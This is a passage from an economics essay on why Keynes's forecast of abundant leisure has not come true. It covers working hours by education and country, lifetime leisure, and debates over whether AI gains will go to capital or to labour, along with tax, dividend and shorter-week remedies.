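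Differences in employment also explain most of the 15 percent gap that puzzled Stiglitz. In 2003–05, men who had jobs did similar amounts of paid work whatever their education. But 92 percent of the more educated had jobs, compared with 83 percent of the less educated, and this difference alone would give the more educated about 11 percent more paid hours per man. The figures by education therefore give little support to the idea that large rewards drove educated men in general to overwork. Freeman's argument fits the best-paid tenth in Costa's study better, because they did work longer days.

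Changes in employment, however, explain less than half of the growth in the leisure gap. Employed men with less education had four more hours of leisure a week than employed men with more education, largely because they did less housework, child care, and religious and civic activity. Neither Friedman's theory nor Freeman's explains this difference.

Friedman's account of a working week that stopped shrinking also needs qualifying, because he counted only people with jobs. Aguiar and Hurst used the diaries to include people without jobs, and found that men's paid work and commuting fell from 51 hours a week in 1965 to 43.5 in 1985 and 40 in 2003–05. Women's rose from 22 to 25.5, but their housework and shopping fell by more than ten hours. Over the whole period, men gained five hours of leisure a week and women three, nearly all of it before 1985.

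### Why the French took more time off

Europeans took far more of their gains as free time than Americans did. Stiglitz reproduces a table from the economist Olivier Blanchard in which the American level is set at 100.

| | Output per hour, 1970 | 2000 | Hours per person, 1970 | 2000 | Output per person, 1970 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 73 | 105 | 99 | 67 | 73 | 71 |
| EU-15 (the European Union's then 15 members) | 65 | 91 | 101 | 77 | 69 | 70 |

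The French overtook the Americans in output per hour, but not in income, because they worked much less. If they had worked American hours in 2000 and produced as much in each extra hour, their output per person would have been 105 instead of 71. They gave up about a third of their possible income for time away from work. Most of the difference in hours came from people with jobs working less, not from unemployment. Freeman found that employed Americans worked 30 percent more over the year than employed people in France and Germany, and that the average American adult worked 40 percent more than the average European. Holidays contributed a good deal to the difference. Stiglitz puts them at seven weeks a year in France and four in the United States, and Freeman reports that many Americans don't use all of theirs.

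France has smaller pay gaps than the United States, so Freeman would expect its short hours. But unions and laws also limit French hours, as he mentions. The economist Edward Prescott attributed Europe's short hours to high taxes on work. Stiglitz objects that those taxes had barely changed since the early 1970s, when Europeans and Americans worked about the same hours. He also cites Stephen Nickell's observation that Scandinavians work longer than people in much of the rich world, despite high taxes and strong unions. Scandinavian incomes are unusually equal, so inequality doesn't easily explain those longer hours either.

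Friedman's theory does not easily explain the gap with Europe either. French hours fell even though output per person grew slightly more slowly in France than in the United States and, by his own account, inequality rose in nearly all the rich countries. A more equal distribution may have helped the French to choose leisure, but a country can evidently work less without growing faster than the United States.

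### Leisure from property

Becker and Rayo distinguish wages from income from property, which may help explain why even people with large pay rises keep working. Most of the wealth of today's high earners is in their skills, which bring in money only while they work. Under one common assumption about preferences, the income and substitution effects of a permanent pay rise cancel out, so hours do not change. Becker and Rayo think this fits the record since 1960 fairly well. They contrast it with the Gulf states, where citizens are said to work only three or four hours a day, close to Keynes's three-hour shift, because most of their income comes from oil. The imported labourers, who get no share of the oil money, work longer days.

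The Gulf comparison is second-hand and rough, but the argument explains why well-paid people work long hours without assuming that pay gaps motivate them. It also complicates Friedman's explanation, since a larger share of the growth in wages might have made the typical family richer without reducing its working hours. Friedman notes that capital's share of income has risen in most advanced economies and that ownership is very unequal. If Becker and Rayo are right, the income most likely to lead people to work less has gone mainly to those who already had plenty of property.

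### Leisure over a lifetime

Keynes's forecast looks less wrong if one counts free time over a lifetime instead of a working week. Zilibotti notes that the median retirement age of American men fell from 70 in 1930 to 62 in 2000, while life expectancy rose by 17 years. Housework may also have shrunk. One estimate is 40 hours a week per household in 1930, and another is 25 hours for married couples in 2001, although Valerie Ramey and Neville Francis found no fall per person over the century. People also spent more time in school, which adds to leisure or reduces it depending on how much they enjoy learning.

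Zilibotti compared the share of waking life after the age of fifteen that an average person would work. The share would be 7.6 percent with a fifteen-hour week and the lifespans and employment rates that Keynes might have assumed. For 2000, Zilibotti assumed that people live to 80, that 70 percent of those under 65 have jobs, and that everyone retires at 65. If people are awake for 112 hours a week, the share is (38 × 0.7 × 50) / (112 × 65), or 18.3 percent, for Americans, who work 38 hours a week, and 14.4 percent for Europeans, who work 30.

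He did not calculate the share for 1930, but applying Zilibotti's assumptions for that period to Friedman's 47-hour week gives about 24 percent. By this rough measure, Americans had moved about a third of the way from 24 percent to Keynes's 7.6 percent by 2000. Europeans had moved nearly three fifths of the way, if they started from the same point.

More than half of the American improvement comes from the ten extra years of life, all of them in retirement. Those years are leisure, but they do not shorten the week of a parent with a full-time job, and Keynes was writing about three-hour shifts for people still at work. They also benefit only people who live long enough, so someone who works until 65 and dies at 66 gains almost nothing.

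## Who captures the gains from AI, 2017 to December 2026

Stiglitz extended his criticism of Keynes to artificial intelligence in a 2017 paper with the economist Anton Korinek, *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*. They recall that Keynes thought everyone might face the problem of too much leisure. They suggest innovation could instead leave that problem to a few very rich people, while most workers fall behind, with wages far below their peak. In their view, economists set themselves too easy a goal if they say technology can make everybody better off but don't explain how.

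### When automation can leave everyone better off

The American economist Paul Krugman points out that David Ricardo, writing during the Industrial Revolution, changed his mind and came to believe that machines could lower wages while raising total output. Meade later had the same fear.

Suppose AI raises a country's yearly income from 100 to 130, but workers' income falls from 60 to 50 while owners' income rises from 40 to 80. If the owners give the workers 15, both groups end up with 65, more than either had before. Korinek and Stiglitz stress that nothing guarantees such a transfer. Without it, workers have good reason to oppose AI, as the Luddites opposed machines in the English textile industry.

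Redistribution may also cost the owners more than it gives the workers, because taxes can discourage investment and people spend effort avoiding them. In the example, the workers need 10 to make up their loss. If each unit that reaches them costs the owners three, the owners pay 30 and are still 10 better off than before AI. If it costs five, they pay 50 and are worse off, so no transfer can benefit both groups. Korinek and Stiglitz think compensation will probably be affordable, since governments can change patents, competition rules and public services as well as taxes.

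If markets work badly enough, everyone can lose from better technology. Korinek and Stiglitz give the example of farming before the Great Depression, when better methods cut crop prices and farm incomes. Many farmers could not afford to move to the cities or to buy what the cities made, so urban workers suffered too. They do not predict that AI will follow this pattern.

Korinek and Stiglitz also defend redistribution as a substitute for insurance. If people could have bought insurance before they knew whether they would be workers or innovators, they would have insured against a fall in wages, and the winners would now owe the losers money. No market for such insurance exists, partly because people can't write contracts about things that haven't been invented yet. Taxes and benefits can serve the same purpose. This argument doesn't establish how much workers should receive, and Korinek and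 Stiglitz accept that full insurance would leave innovators with little reason to innovate.

Stiglitz has repeated the warning in interviews. In 2025 he told Columbia Business School that AI could raise GDP but also inequality and unemployment. *Nobel laureate Joe Stiglitz says not only can AI take your job* (Gioino, 2026) reports his complaint that the "tech bros" who promote AI also want smaller government, which would weaken the help displaced workers need. He is more hopeful about the long run. Columbia University's *Joseph Stiglitz says buckle up before the great AI 'reallocation' era arrives* (2026) summarises an interview in which he expected a painful transition, after which AI might become a useful coworker.

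In *Steering Technological Progress*, Korinek and Stiglitz (2026) consider whether governments should favour inventions that raise the demand for labour. They argue that as technology makes labour less valuable, such steering at first becomes more worthwhile, but that past a certain point it becomes less worthwhile and governments do better to redistribute income.

### If capital earned nearly all income

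*Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025) starts from the French economist Thomas Piketty's claim that inequality tends to grow without limit unless wars, spendthrift heirs or strong redistribution interrupt it. In his account, the rich save more of their income and earn higher returns, so they own a growing share of all capital. Trammell, an economist, and Patel, a podcaster, think Piketty was wrong about the past but that his claim will probably hold in the future.

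Concentrated ownership of something makes incomes much more unequal only if that thing earns a large share of all income. Two private firms produce 60 to 80 percent of America's carrots, for example, but this hardly affects inequality. Capital has historically earned between 20 and 40 percent of income in developed countries. Its share did not keep growing, because new equipment needed workers. When there are more hammers than workers to use them, returns on hammers fall and wages rise. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labour, at least in the United States.

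They expect AI and robots to remove this limit. If machines can run, repair and build other machines, they stay useful however many there are. In Solow's terms, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour would then rise above one, and capital's share of income would climb towards 100 percent.

The distribution of income would then depend on who owned what. Trammell and Patel put the American Gini coefficient at 0.42 for income and 0.75 for wealth, on a scale where 1 means one person has everything. If all income came from capital and every asset earned the same return, income would be as unequal as wealth. But poorer families hold much of their wealth in their homes, which would gain little from automation. Company shares would gain more, and the Gini coefficient for share ownership is above 0.9. The highest income Gini coefficient recorded in any country is 0.63, in South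 Africa in 2014.

The wealthiest tenth of American households own 93 percent of publicly traded shares. Meade's formula for a group's share of income can be used to estimate how much they would gain if more income went to capital. If they received 93 percent of all capital income, which overstates their position today, and 30 percent of earnings, a rise in capital's share of income from 30 to 70 percent would raise their share of total income from 49 to 74 percent.

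Inequality could keep growing after that, because the fastest-growing companies often sell shares only to large investors. Private firms held 8 percent of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19 percent now. Poor countries would also lose their main way of catching up, which has been importing equipment and employing underused workers more productively. That would make it even harder for them to reach the abundance Keynes foresaw.

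A falling labour share need not mean falling wages, however, and Trammell and Patel accept that wages might be very high even under full automation. Someone earning eight times today's wage could afford Keynes's short week even if the owners of capital received 95 percent of all income. Their essay therefore gives more reason to worry about relative incomes and political power than about whether ordinary people could afford to work less.

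### Why the labour share might not collapse

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, replies that capital's share of income can rise without reaching 100 percent. It would reach 100 percent only if machines replaced people perfectly in every task or capital kept growing forever. People keep investing only while the return on a new machine covers its loss of value and rewards them for waiting. Albrecht puts that reward at 3 to 5 percent a year and thinks advanced AI hardware might lose 30 percent of its value a year, mostly because better models replace it. Investors would then need an annual return of over 30 percent, however many machines already existed.

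The production function that illustrated Solow's argument can show where investment would stop. With an elasticity of 1.5, an extra unit of capital earns ⅓ × (y/k)^(2/3), where y and k are output and capital per worker. This return starts at 33 percent a year and falls as capital accumulates, but never below 3.7 percent.

| Return investors need | Capital per worker, compared with the start | Capital share | Wage, compared with the start |
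|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.4 times | 43% | 1.4 times |
| 10% | 30 times | 61% | 2.9 times |
| 5% | about 1,900 times | 86% | 23 times |
| Below 3.7% | grows without limit | approaches 100% | grows without limit |

The numbers are only illustrative, but they support Albrecht's point that easy substitution alone does not drive the labour share to zero. Inequality remains a concern, because a capital share of 61 percent would be far above anything in the historical record, and Albrecht himself finds a large rise plausible. His argument from obsolescence is also weaker than it looks, because old machines lose value when new ones are better or cheaper, and the same savings then buy more capacity.

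Competition might also pass the gains to consumers. Marginal Revolution's *The wisdom of Garett Jones* (2026) reports the economist Garett Jones's suggestion that capital could become so abundant that, like air, it had no price. Capital's share of income would then be zero. The blog calls this a thought experiment, not a prediction.

Labour could also keep its share because people want some things from other people, such as live music. Trammell sets out this case in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), using the satisfaction formula

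u = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L)),

where K is the quantity of machine-made goods and L the quantity of human work. The value of one more unit is 10e^(−K) for machine-made goods and e^(−L) for human work, and prices follow these values. If L stays at 1, people spend 91 percent of their money on machine-made goods when K is 1, 48 percent when K is 5 and about 1 percent when K is 10. Most people would then make a living by performing for one another, rather as Meade hoped they might if everyone owned property.

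Trammell doubts that this will happen. Natural beaches and patented products may stay as scarce as human performers, and armies and advertisers may keep buying machines to outdo their rivals. An evening at a concert also takes time that people could spend on superb machine-made entertainment. Wages in the arts, entertainment and recreation are now less than 0.6 percent of American GDP, so they would have to grow enormously to replace the pay that automation removed. Even then, most of the money might go to a few stars.

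### Shorter hours instead of fewer jobs

The American economist Dean Baker argues that less need for work does not have to mean fewer jobs, because working hours are not fixed. Baker (2026) makes this case in *Big insight for the AI will take all the jobs gang*, published in October. He made it earlier that year in Common Dreams' *The GOP Wants to Put Workers Under AI's Thumb*, where he described the fear that AI will take all the jobs as a prediction of a huge productivity boom. Productivity has been rising for more than 200 years, he wrote, and the known way to deal with it is to shorten hours. In another article, he notes that Western Europeans have already taken part of their gains as shorter hours.

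Alex Tabarrok, another American economist, argues that 40 percent unemployment and a three-day week are the same thing, according to Fortune (2026). Both cut total work by two fifths, but they distribute income very differently. Suppose 100 people each work five days a week for £100 a day. If 40 lose their jobs, the other 60 still earn £500 a week and the 40 earn nothing. If everyone works three days instead, each earns £300, and daily pay would have to rise by two thirds to restore their old income.

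Baker's argument answers the fear of technological unemployment well but answers Stiglitz only partly. Like Keynes's wish to share out the remaining work, it depends on higher hourly pay or another source of income. Robert Reich, a former US labour secretary, expects neither. Futurism quotes him predicting that a four-day week will probably bring four days' pay, so most workers will become poorer or take a second job.

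People may also prefer to spend the time they save on more work. Econlib compares AI with the washing machine, which freed many women to take jobs. The diaries that Aguiar and Hurst studied suggest that paid work took up only part of the time saved, since American women's housework fell by far more than their paid work rose.

### Evidence up to December 2026

Time that AI saves at work does not automatically become leisure. Fortune reports that AI has cut some eight-hour tasks to as little as two hours, but executives are not sending workers home early. The report covers striking cases, so it does not show how much time a typical worker saves. A Big Think essay on the four-day week complains that economists have paid less attention to hours than to jobs.

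The clearest effect of AI on jobs so far is on young people. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (August 2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. They did not find a general loss of jobs. The gap compares groups of workers, so it does not mean that AI destroyed 19 percent of the young workers' jobs. It is still a worrying sign for Keynes's forecast, because these young people are getting less work without any obvious claim on the income that AI produces.

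The American labour share has fallen, but it is hard to say how much AI has contributed. Trammell and Patel report that capital's share has recently been as high as 44 percent in business outside farming. For the whole economy, capital's share is lower and has changed less. Gioino cites economists at the Bank of America Institute who found that recent productivity gains have gone into profits while labour income has fallen as a share of GDP. But the long decline that Solow documented began well before modern AI.

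Share prices also suggest that investors expect capital to do well. According to Slashdot's *The Big Money in Today's Economy Is Going To Capital, Not Labor* (2026), American households' stock wealth has risen from 200 percent of a year's disposable income in 2019 to almost 300 percent. Share prices reflect expected future profits as well as current profits, and the expectations may be wrong.

These early figures cannot show what fuller automation would do. While some important tasks still require people, AI can make those people more valuable, and Trammell and Patel think the labour share might rise. Once machines could do the remaining tasks too, the effect could reverse. A stable or falling labour share in 2026 would therefore neither confirm nor refute their forecast.

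### Taxes, dividends, ownership and a shorter week

Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, analyse scenarios that combine faster growth, greater inequality, job losses and a larger share of income going to capital. They consider responses including support for workers who lose their jobs and changes to how capital is taxed and owned.

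Trammell and Patel propose a global tax on capital, with higher rates for larger fortunes. The tax would have to be global because robot factories could move almost anywhere. They also want to tax large inheritances and top up small ones. This should discourage saving less than the capital tax would, since about half of what people leave is money they did not live to spend.

Albrecht objects that workers would end up paying a tax on capital. Suppose investors require a 10 percent return after tax, and the government takes a fifth of capital income. Machines must then earn 12.5 percent before tax, so people build fewer of them. In the production function above, wages rise to 2.1 times their original level instead of 2.9. Even if workers received all the revenue, they would have only 2.7 times their original income. A global tax would not prevent this, because people can respond by saving less.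 But the example assumes that nobody will accept a lower return. If the rich save for status or for their heirs regardless of the return, more of the tax falls on them.

A tax on land would avoid the problem, since landlords cannot move land abroad or make less of it. Korinek and Stiglitz expect that, in the long run, the gains from machines that replace workers will go to the owners of whatever people cannot reproduce, and governments could then tax those gains without doing any damage. But Trammell and Patel estimate that natural resources earn only about 5 percent of world income, and think that share may stay low for a long time. Until it rises, the tax could not pay for much redistribution.

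Governments could also pay everyone an equal dividend from a flat tax on consumption, an idea described in a note added to Trammell and Patel's essay in January 2026. At a rate of 20 percent, someone who spent £20,000 would pay £4,000 in tax and someone who spent £1 million would pay £200,000, but both would receive the same dividend. The tax would not penalise saving, because the rate would be the same whenever people spent their money. For the same reason, it would not stop the most determined savers from eventually owning nearly all the capital and holding the political power that comes with it. A public fund that held capital for everyone would prevent that, but would give great power to whoever controlled it.

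Freeman proposes that employees own part of the robots that replace them. This would give workers a second income as their wages fell behind, but it would not help people without jobs, and fully automated firms would have hardly any employees to own them. Opening ownership to the public would reach more people. Trammell and Patel suggest lighter rules for companies that sell shares to the public, or heavier ones for those that stay private. They also mention a 2025 proposal by the philosopher Nick Bostrom to merge the leading AI projects into a few publicly traded companies that governments would regulate like utilities. But about a quarter of Americans have no wealth, and many of them could not buy shares unless someone gave them the money.

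Baker's shorter working week would more directly help people who lack work. In Scientific American's *Unregulated AI Will Worsen Inequality, Warns Nobel-Winning Economist Joseph Stiglitz*, Stiglitz has also suggested it to soften the effects of AI. A law could limit hours, but Reich objects that employers would cut weekly pay to match. Meade's objection also applies, since a legal limit would stop people from working more even if they needed the money.

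All these remedies need political support, which AI may make harder to build. Balcazar argues in *AI taking your job isn't the only problem, it's dividing workers too* that workers are unlikely to unite, because AI helps some and harms others. Korinek and Stiglitz think innovators should support redistribution to avoid a backlash, but each company gains by leaving the cost to others. During the Industrial Revolution, employers also had reason to support public education, because they needed skilled workers. If machines become capable enough, their owners will no longer have that reason.
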